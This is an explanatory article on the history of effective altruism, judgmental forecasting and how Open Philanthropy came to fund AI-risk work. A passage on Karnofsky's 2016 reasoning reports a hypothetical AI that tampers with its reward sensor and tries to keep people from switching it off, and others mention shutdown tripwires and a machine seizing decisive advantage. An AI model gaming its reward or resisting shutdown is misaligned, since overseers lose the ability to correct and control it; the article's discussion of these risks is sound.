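# Effective altruism and AI forecasting: how one community came to fund and staff work on AI risk and prediction

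## What effective altruism, existential risk and judgmental forecasting are

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its first organisations worked mostly on poverty and disease. Its members later became a main source of money and staff for work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence and for a small forecasting industry. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Judgmental forecasting is the practice of using human judgement to give explicit probabilities for defined events, and scoring them once the outcomes are known.

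### Effective altruism

The usual starting point is an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in late 1971, while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food and shelter. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) argues from the principle that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to do so. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Few readers object to that, but the principle makes no exception for distance or for the number of other people who could help and don't. A stranger in Bengal therefore has the same claim as a neighbour's child. Singer considered the reply that £5 from everybody would be enough, so nobody owes more than £5. He rejected it because not everybody gives £5. He concluded that giving to famine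 relief is a duty, and that people are wrong to treat it as optional generosity.

The essay leaves open which gift does the most good. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance, looked for the best charities with some colleagues and found little usable data. In 2007 they set up GiveWell to evaluate charities full time, according to *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher influenced by Singer's argument, calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24. If he kept living like a student on a professor's salary, he could give about £1 million over his life, enough for some 42,000 cures. In November 2009 he, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. Sixty-four people joined in the first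 year, with pledges worth $21 million.

MacAskill and Ben Todd began 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers, in February 2011. Later that year the two groups wanted a joint charity so that they could pay staff, and seventeen members chose the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" in a vote. They had not planned a public role for the charity, but the wider movement adopted the term "effective altruism" as its own name. Also in 2011, GiveWell formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-linked funder, grew out of that partnership and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

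Effective altruists also compare whole problems, which is harder than comparing two charities that treat the same disease. They call this cause prioritisation, and they judge each problem on three things: scale (how much harm it does), neglectedness (how little money and work already go into it) and tractability (how much of it extra work would solve). In an invented example, the world loses 10 million years of healthy life a year to problem A. Donors already spend $1 billion a year on it, and doubling that sum would remove 10% of the harm. Another $1 million would raise spending by 0.1% and remove about 0.01% of the harm, or 1,000 years of healthy life. Problem B takes only 1 million years of healthy life a year and is harder to solve, since doubling the spending would remove 5% of the harm. But donors spend just $10 million a year on it, so another $1 million would raise spending by 10%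 and remove about 0.5% of the harm, or 5,000 years.

So extra money does five times as much good when spent on the smaller, less tractable problem, because so few people work on it. This result is only as reliable as its inputs, and the tractability figures in particular are usually guesses. The calculation also assumes that a tenth of the extra money achieves a tenth of the effect. Still, this kind of reasoning can lead someone who began with malaria nets to problems that hardly anyone else funds.

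### Existential risk and the rationalist community

Richard Chappell, a philosopher and proponent of EA, named its three big causes today in an explainer by the news agency AFP, which The Standard ran in autumn 2026: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. He called the last the most controversial. Existential risks are the most extreme of these catastrophic risks. Many effective altruists who work on them hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, though effective altruists mostly use the term for preventing catastrophic harm.

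Concern about AI came to EA largely from the rationalist community, a neighbouring online group interested in clear reasoning and AI risk. It took shape on the group blogs Overcoming Bias and, later, LessWrong. Its central writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far cleverer than people might kill everyone, as The Standard notes. Rationalists start from the question of how to think well and effective altruists from how to help, and a person can care a lot about one and little about the other.

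Many people belong to both movements. The first EA Summit, a week-long meeting near San Francisco in 2013, brought together staff of GiveWell, Giving What We Can, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In EA's early years, global poverty had more support than existential risk, so AFP's explainer oversimplifies when it credits both movements with the conviction that preventing human extinction should be a top priority. In the first survey of EA, in 2014, 813 people counted themselves as members and could name as many causes as they liked. According to the EA Forum history, 71% of them supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of the causes that the rationalists cared about, which were listed as "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (existential risk).

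Both groups also habitually state their beliefs as probabilities. They could draw on two older lines of work in doing so, one on betting markets and one on the psychology of judgement.

### Prediction markets

Robin Hanson (1990), later an economist at George Mason University, complained in *Could Gambling Save Science* that academics are rewarded for telling a good story and being popular with insiders, and too rarely for being right. He added that when a scientific question matters for policy, the public hears from the most extreme people on each side. As a remedy, he proposed "idea futures", a market in which anyone could bet on how a dispute would eventually turn out, and the current odds would serve as the expert consensus.

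His best example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Opponents called it "impossible", and he died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take the theory seriously. With a market, Wegener could have offered small bets at odds that implied at least a 20% chance he would be proved right. Instead of ignoring or ridiculing him, his opponents would have had to either accept the 20%, which implied that his research was worth pursuing, or risk their own money to push the odds down.

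In such a market, now called a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price can be read as a probability. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, describe the standard contract, which pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. A price of $0.60 implies a 60% chance. A trader who believes the true chance is 80% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Traders without relevant knowledge lose money and tend to leave.

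*Futarchy*, Hanson's later proposal for governing by such markets, collects fairly good evidence of their accuracy. Racetrack odds improve on racing experts, orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales. Hanson also concedes that markets can overprice long shots when trading is expensive, and that prices may swing too much over the long term. The successes he cites all involve questions that settle soon, and many of those questions recur. But from early on he hoped to use markets for other kinds of questions. He began *Idea Futures*, a version for the futurist magazine *Extropy*, by asking readers whether cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of revival, is technically feasible.

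A forecasting platform collects probabilities without any trading. On Metaculus, the best-known one, users enter their own probability for a question, and the site combines the entries and tracks each user's performance. Kalshi and Manifold are prediction markets, where users trade with real money on Kalshi and play money on Manifold. Forecasters on a platform risk only their standing or a prize, rather than a stake as they would on a market. Money does not seem to be essential to accuracy. In the experiments that Mellers and colleagues review, the best polls of forecasters, with answers combined by the best methods, often did as well as prediction markets or better.

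### Scoring a forecast

Putting a number on a belief prevents misunderstanding. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success. According to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, the chiefs wrote of "a fair chance", and President Kennedy allegedly took this to mean better odds. A number can also be checked, though a single event rarely settles much, because a 70% forecast is not proved wrong when the event doesn't happen.

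A good forecaster is well calibrated and can also tell events that will happen from events that won't. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so over many forecasts, about 70% of the events to which a person gives a 70% chance should happen. Most people are overconfident, and events they call 99% certain fail to happen far more often than one time in a hundred. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell the wet days from the dry ones.

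The Brier score rewards both. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Because the score squares errors, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she says 70%, her average score will be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it will be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%. If she claims certainty, it will be 0.30.

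Scores in this literature can be misread because some researchers, including those behind the tournament below, add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". On a yes-or-no question, that doubles the score. The 70% forecast then gets 0.18 instead of 0.09, the scale runs from 0 to 2, and always forecasting 50% gets 0.5.

### The Good Judgment Project

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and are scored by the same rule. The largest one began with the US intelligence agencies, whose research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), already had classified prediction markets by 2010, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA funded five university groups to forecast hundreds of world events using any methods they chose. One question was whether Silvio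 Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, and built experiments into their entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The researchers recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and paid them $150 to $250 a year, plus a bonus for returning, regardless of their accuracy. In the first year they randomly assigned 1,593 people to receive either no training or about 45 minutes of training on scenarios or probability, and to work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in a team. Another 653 people traded on a prediction market. For the second year the researchers put the 60 best performers,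 about the top 2%, in five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters, a word that now covers anyone who ranked in about the top 2% of a large tournament.

The second-year scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, depend on how long before the close of a question people made the forecast:

| Forecasters, year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
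| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle column, a score of 0.39 is equivalent to always putting 56% on the answer that turned out right on yes-or-no questions. The superforecasters' 0.19 corresponds to about 69%, which is much better but still far from perfect. Training helped less, and in the first week the trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones.

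For its official entry, the project averaged its volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then moved the average further from 50%, so that 70% might become 90%, because each forecaster has only part of the available information, which leaves a plain average too close to 50%. The project won in all four years with this method. According to Tetlock's figures, quoted in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019), the entry beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, which seems to mean that its Brier scores were lower by those percentages.

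About 70% of superforecasters kept their rank from one year to the next, so luck cannot explain much of their success. It is less clear what made them good. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* later reanalyzed the same data with a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying ability from the forecasts he or she chose to make. It found that the effects of teams and training on that ability shrank, vanished or in some cases reversed after controlling for other variables.

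Tetlock also reported that the project did 25 to 30% better than a prediction market of professional analysts with classified information. The amateurs' and professionals' forecasts were pooled by different methods, so this comparison cannot show by itself that the amateurs judged better. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a small research consultancy, accepts that some teams of forecasters do better than large crowds and simple statistical rules, but treats superiority over experts as a separate claim.

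IARPA's questions mostly ran for more than a month and less than a year, and its staff chose them so that a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Kokotajlo, who wrote for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, acknowledged that results on such questions are not direct evidence about forecasting the distant events his colleagues wanted to predict. He still thought the methods were worth imitating, because people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others.

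### Risks with no past cases

Most risk analysis starts by counting past events. Mellers and colleagues give the yearly risk of death from floods in the United States as 1 in 8 million, a figure anyone can derive from records. Forecasters call such a frequency a base rate, and the set of past cases behind it a reference class. Even with good records, people can disagree about which cases belong in the class. For a war or cyberattack of a kind that has never occurred, there may be no reference class, and a probability can then only express how strongly someone believes the outcome will happen, given the evidence. Some thinkers, including John Maynard Keynes, doubted that probabilities for unique events mean anything. The tournament partly answers that doubt, because its forecasters gave probabilities for one-off political events and did much better than chance.

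Advanced AI is harder to forecast because there are no past arrivals to count. EA's main funder has framed its question around transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, usually with a probability for each date, is called a timeline. One approach is to break the question into steps. The EA Forum's *Forecasting* page cites the forecaster Eli Lifland, who split the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI before 2100 into six steps. He gave them probabilities of 80%, 85%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, each conditional on the steps before it, which multiply to about 35%. Since these are one forecaster's judgements, estimates ten percentage points lower at each step would also be reasonable, and they multiply to about 16%.

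Errors of that size directly affect cause prioritisation. In the comparison of problems A and B, statisticians could in principle count the harm. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the expected harm is the loss multiplied by its probability, so lowering the probability estimate from 10% to 0.1% makes the expected harm a hundred times smaller. People who want donors to fund work on AI risk therefore have to argue from probabilities, which requires forecasts.

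## The arguments that moved effective altruists towards AI

Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky wrote most of the texts behind EA's turn to AI. Bostrom, a philosopher, led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky, of GiveWell, publicly rejected their argument, then accepted it and made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy. He described the change in 2016, at greatest length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

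### Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from the number of people the universe could support. If humanity can settle other star systems, every year of delay means that a huge number of people never live. The title refers to this loss from delay, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* explains, although later writers often use the phrase for what would be lost through extinction.

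Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than developing technology quickly. Suppose the resources within humanity's reach last a billion years. A delay of ten million years would waste 1% of them, the same amount on average as a rise of one percentage point in the risk of extinction. Realistic delays are much shorter, so a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophes.

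Some readers took the essay as advice on where to donate. The investor and blogger Peter (2007), in a post also called *Astronomical Waste*, read it to mean that, under most ethical systems that are neither selfish nor parochial, philanthropy should go mainly to preventing the extinction of intelligent life.

Bostrom's essay gives a reason to worry about extinction from any cause, and Yudkowsky's early papers on "Friendly AI" gave one to worry about AI in particular. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, summarised the institute's argument as he understood it. Somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 to 100 years, by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that ranks outcomes, and will try to bring about the highest-ranked one. People will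 not be able to stop it, so the ranking has to fit reasonably well with what they want. Without great care it won't, because the things people value are a tiny part of everything a machine could aim at. Researchers therefore need a theory of how to make an AGI "Friendly" before anyone builds one.

The argument requires only a very capable system whose behaviour is incompatible with human well-being. The system doesn't have to be conscious or wish anyone ill, as Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* points out.

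Karnofsky heard both arguments in 2007 from people such as Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar. They gave him Bostrom's essay and told him AI was an especially important risk. He enjoyed the discussions and agreed that a powerful AI need not share human values. He tried such arguments on friends, who generally felt that they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

### Karnofsky's objections

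In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to donate. A year later he argued about it with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, who supported the institute. In the transcript that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly, but admitted that nobody knew when they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this uncertainty was his objection, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet.

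His 2012 post made three objections. For the first, he supposed that the institute had built an AGI it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result itself. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so Karnofsky expected AGI to work that way too, and he thought a tool would be much safer. Yudkowsky had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals in order to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this argument vague and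 thought it left the example of ordinary software unanswered.

Finally, he considered the institute's scenario too specific. He thought there was a greater than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

The post also criticised the organisation because few impressive people had endorsed its arguments and because it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. The post became the most-upvoted article LessWrong had ever had, according to the Alignment Forum page *Holden Karnofsky*. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not been clearly answered in writing.

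Karnofsky still called existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside until better organisations appeared.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky had been sceptical largely because he assumed that if AI were so dangerous, people with relevant expertise would say so. Few did, so he thought they probably had good counterarguments that they weren't bothering to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he began to meet more people who worked in machine learning, and found that many of their colleagues had no interest in AI risk and no particular reason for dismissing it.

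In January 2014 his team began the short investigation behind Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which calls it plausible that people will develop systems this century that can do many or all of the mental tasks humans do. That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the case. It describes how a machine might use its greater intelligence to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

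Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out. He thought it made much the same case as the Singularity Institute, though more clearly and carefully, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it won a lot of praise, and the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and he saw no AI researcher make the point he had made about tools and agents. A conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015, run by the Future of Life Institute, convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

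The book influenced Karnofsky mainly through its reception. That reception was good evidence against his earlier assumption but much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because experts who have not thought about a question cannot confirm an answer to it. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

He had technical reasons too. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the most reward, and it seemed that this might produce agents more easily than tools. He had also imagined a tool whose reasoning people could inspect, but deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached its answers. In his long account for Open Philanthropy, he considered his friends' influence as well. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and he thought his social circle had played a relatively minor part,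 though readers have only his word for this.

In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this estimate moderately robust and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He sorted the dangers into misuse by people such as terrorists and dictators, accidents with systems that pursue the wrong goals, and wider effects such as job losses.

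In September, Karnofsky (2016) described a more general change in his thinking in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He used to distrust simple arguments that reach surprising conclusions, especially when nobody could test them against results. He had come to think that such arguments generally deserve serious attention until someone finds a flaw. Reading about the history of philanthropy helped persuade him, because he found many donors who seemed to have achieved a lot mainly by reasoning well. He wrote that this change was a major factor in the organisation's decision to fund this work.

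### The argument in five premises

Together, these texts contain an argument with five premises:

1. The future may hold very many lives.
2. Advanced AI may arrive within decades.
3. It may go catastrophically wrong.
4. Extra work lowers the chance that it does.
5. Few people do such work, so additional money or staff can make a real difference.

Bostrom's essay supplied the first premise. *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's papers argued for the third, and Karnofsky's May 2016 post made the case to donors for the second, fourth and fifth.

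An example shows how the premises combine, using Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and otherwise invented figures. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such AI then kills everyone, making the overall risk 0.5%. Suppose also that another $1 billion of safety work would reduce this risk by a thousandth of its size, or 1 in 200,000. If a trillion lives are at stake, the money saves 5 million of them on average, at $200 each. If a good health charity can save a life for $5,000, the safety work is 25 times as cost-effective.

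If only the 8 billion people alive today count and every other number stays the same, the same $1 billion saves 40,000 lives on average, at $25,000 each, and the health charity is five times as cost-effective. The conclusion in this example therefore depends on the first premise. The calculation multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold. But estimates of the future population can differ by many factors of ten, and a large enough estimate outweighs almost any pessimism about the other inputs.

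The fifth premise affects the result by changing how much an extra dollar achieves. If the field already had ten times as much money and each new dollar therefore achieved a tenth as much, the cost would rise from $200 to $2,000 per life.

### Objections and replies

The example counts a person who is never born as a loss equal to a person who dies. Many people disagree, because an unborn person doesn't exist to be harmed. A longtermist can compromise and count each future life as a tenth of a present one, which still gives a cost of about $2,000 per life. No such compromise will satisfy someone who gives merely possible people no weight, and for that person the cost is $25,000.

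David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, also doubts the estimates. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, he discusses how people overestimate existential risk, with population dynamics as one of the topics. Very large estimates of the future population assume that people will fill the available room, but birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer. A civilisation able to support a trillion people at once might therefore contain only a few billion.

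Thorstad also questions the assumptions about risk. Surprisingly, a high risk in every century weakens the case for reducing it. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in every century. If it survives this one, it will last five centuries on average, including the present one. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% therefore adds a tenth of five centuries, or 50 years, to humanity's expected future. If the risk is only 1% per century, survivors can expect 100 centuries, but halving this century's risk lowers it by only half a percentage point, so the gain is again 50 years. With a steady 20% risk and 10 billion lives per century, about 50 billion lives in the example depend on humanity's survival, instead of a trillion. This raises the cost to $4,000 per life, hardly better than the health charity.

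Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century once people have learned to handle AI and other new technologies, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 centuries if it survives until then, and the same cut from 20% to 10% adds 100 centuries in expectation. The reply works, but it assumes something about conditions thousands of years from now, for which there is very little evidence. This assumption seems to be the weakest part of the longtermist case.

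The second premise, about timing, requires only a modest chance that transformative AI will arrive soon. Karnofsky conceded that transformative AI could be more than 100 years away, and he had once thought that AI would change so much by then that present technical work would be useless. But he argued that, given a 10% chance of arrival within 20 years, donors could plan for the early scenario, in which such work was more likely to be relevant. The 10% was his own judgement, and he called it highly debatable. Open Philanthropy later produced more formal estimates, including the biological anchors report on timelines and Joe Carlsmith's report on the danger.

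Sceptics could dispute the third premise with Karnofsky's old point that people can simply build tools. In 2016 he answered that point with the example of a system that learns to play Atari games, with the score as its reward. A much more capable system with access to the outside world could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, then try to keep people from switching it off. This would be a correct solution to the problem its programmers set, and testing might not reveal it. The example shows how an accident could happen, but not how likely one is. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a global catastrophe of this kind was not highly likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions.

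He also asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoke to 25 of them. He found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. But most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, and a few prominent ones who he suspected were sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations are only weak evidence.

One objection to the fourth premise is that people may not be able to influence the far future on purpose. Even some who thought nearly all value lay there had this doubt. According to *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, an early guide to the movement, Karnofsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that nearer-term goals such as reducing poverty might do more for the far future than direct attempts to shape it. Extinction is a partial exception because it is permanent, so preventing it would affect the far future without anyone having to steer events for thousands of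 years afterwards. But people would still have to prevent it, and if no catastrophe happened, nobody could check what had averted it.

Karnofsky replied in 2016 that donors could support a growing field even if its first projects failed. He also warned that the work could backfire, because exaggerated press reports might lead to bad regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject.

Critics also object to any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by huge stakes. Many early supporters of the Singularity Institute told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. This resembles Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle whose name comes from the institute. A stranger demands a wallet and promises to save a quadrillion lives in return. However unlikely he is to be telling the truth, he can always name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet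 seem right. Karnofsky and the institute's leading figures rejected this reasoning. Karnofsky later found that key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute expected to show that their main scenarios were fairly likely, with a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

Their reply addresses the chance of a catastrophe, but a single donor's effect on that chance is still tiny. In the example above, a gift of $1,000 lowers the risk by 1 in 200 billion. Defenders can compare this to voting, which many people think is worthwhile even though one vote almost never decides an election. But past elections give some idea of how often a single vote matters, and there is no such record for AI safety.

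It was already uncertain in 2016 whether AI risk was neglected. Karnofsky worried that *Superintelligence*, the conference and a gift from Elon Musk had drawn enough attention to make further funding unnecessary. He decided they had not, because most AI research still did not address these risks and he knew of no other private funder of similar size with the same focus.

Critics also argue that attention to future catastrophes displaces attention to the harm AI already does. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe an apparent conflict between people concerned with immediate harms and those concerned with the risks of future systems. Open letters, press coverage and social media had made the conflict more visible, and it influenced how people framed debates about AI. This shows that the two groups compete in public, but not that one loses money or political attention when the other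 gains it. They could also help each other by making politicians take AI seriously.

The trade-off is clearer within a single organisation. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on job losses and inequality caused by AI, because those would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and receive more attention from others. Open Philanthropy also gave AI risk more senior staff time than its other causes that year. People who accept the five premises will see this as ordinary cause prioritisation, while critics who reject one of them will see it as a real loss to other causes.

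### The case without longtermism

People can worry about AI without valuing the far future. Karnofsky's post mentions possible permanent effects, but it relies on his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, not on counting future generations. That is soon enough to affect most people now alive. If misuse or an accident could then cause a global catastrophe, ordinary concern for oneself, one's children and strangers is reason enough to spend money on prevention.

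This version avoids the dispute about unborn people and Thorstad's objections to estimates of the long-run future, but its other premises have to be stronger. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the safety work in the example costs $25,000 per life saved, which is worse than the health charity. If $1 billion reduced the risk by a hundredth of its size instead of a thousandth, the cost would fall to $2,500 per life, and the safety work would be twice as cost-effective as the charity. When future generations aren't counted, the choice between AI safety and malaria nets therefore depends on how much the safety work reduces the risk, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

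### Did the movement drift towards AI or start there?

There are two common histories of how these ideas became so important in EA. In the first, the movement drifted from poverty to AI. The student magazine 34th Street (2026) writes that EA's priorities shifted until a plurality of its efforts went to preventing human extinction by a rogue AI. In the second, AI was there from the start. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, complains that the usual story about Peter Singer leaves out EA's roots in AI circles. She notes that Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement had its name.

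Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, has made the most detailed case for an early start. For *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), she followed EA's online discussions for four years without taking part and analysed 4,836 public texts by its organisations, leaders, members and funders. She argues that EA addressed two audiences in the same words. To the public, "doing good" impartially meant helping poor people in distant countries, but to committed members it increasingly meant helping people in the distant future, above all by preventing extinction.

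The dates support much of her account. Toby Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007. Bostrom helped design Giving What We Can's first logo. That same year, Carl Shulman used a utilitarian forum to set out an agenda that Gleiberman calls virtually identical to later longtermism. Beckstead, who co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, was working on existential risk for his doctorate by 2011 while presenting himself to the press as a campaigner against poverty.

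Gleiberman's evidence about motives is more mixed. The organiser Jonas Vollmer said in 2018 that his group prioritised the long-term future but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities. But many of her sources are public posts, and Singer's popular 2015 book discusses existential risk and MIRI in its last chapter. *Why do effective altruists support the causes we do?*, an article for members, openly lists preventing existential risks beside global poverty and animal suffering. Gleiberman herself says that the agenda was "hidden in plain sight" and that she doesn't doubt anyone's sincerity. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* draws on her work to accuse the leaders of recruiting people under false pretences, a stronger charge than her evidence supports. Because she read texts and did not interview members, she can show what people wrote to each audience more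 reliably than why they wrote it.

GiveWell's history is also evidence against the claim that AI was there from the start. Karnofsky had known the arguments since 2007 but publicly declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2010 and 2012. He changed his mind between 2013 and 2015 and explained why. He also recalled that altruism did not seem central to the rationalists he met in 2007, and that articles on effective giving were rare on LessWrong before 2010. EA seems to have grown out of two groups that knew each other early and gradually merged, one concerned mainly with charity and the other with reasoning and AI.

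William MacAskill wrote in 2012 that new effective altruists tended to begin with poverty or animal suffering and were then often persuaded by the arguments about existential risk. His remark supports both histories, since it describes individual members changing their minds and shows that a founder already knew and approved of the pattern. In *The Hidden Cost of Shifting Away from Poverty*, Freitas-Groff (2017) observed that the Centre for Effective Altruism and members active online had been moving towards a focus on the far future, while ordinary members had moved less or not at all. He thought the reasons for the shift were sound but worried that the movement would become too abstract to appeal to many people.

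Whether early supporters have grounds for complaint therefore depends on which organisation they supported. GiveWell's donors in 2012 could read its co-founder's objections to the Singularity Institute online. People who joined Giving What We Can in 2011 pledged specifically to fight poverty in developing countries, and its publicity gave them little reason to expect that the movement growing around it would turn to AI. They could still give their own money to fight poverty.

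## How the main funder estimated the date and danger of advanced AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained his estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He did not base the estimate on a formal model. He counted AI as transformative if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs, at about the cost of employing people, or if it could replace the scientists needed to develop a technology that changed the world as much as farming or industry had. A system could meet either condition while lacking many human abilities.

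Karnofsky looked at expert surveys first. The one he found most useful had asked leading AI researchers when machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median year they gave for a 10% chance of this was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky gave these answers little weight because he thought the researchers had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. He also suspected that people who engage with such questions are unusually enthusiastic about the technology.

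He relied more on long technical conversations with three friends he had met through GiveWell and EA: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were junior machine learning researchers, and he warned that they weren't a representative sample. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) Most of his evidence came from undocumented conversations like these, so outsiders could not check the estimate.

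### The Worldview Investigations team

Open Philanthropy later tried to put its reasoning in writing. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that when he joined at the beginning of 2019, it was starting a Worldview Investigations team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially those about AI. Someone summed up the hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team aimed to follow the example of GiveWell's public reports on malaria nets, so that a thoughtful reader who distrusted the staff could follow the argument and either accept it or say where it went wrong.

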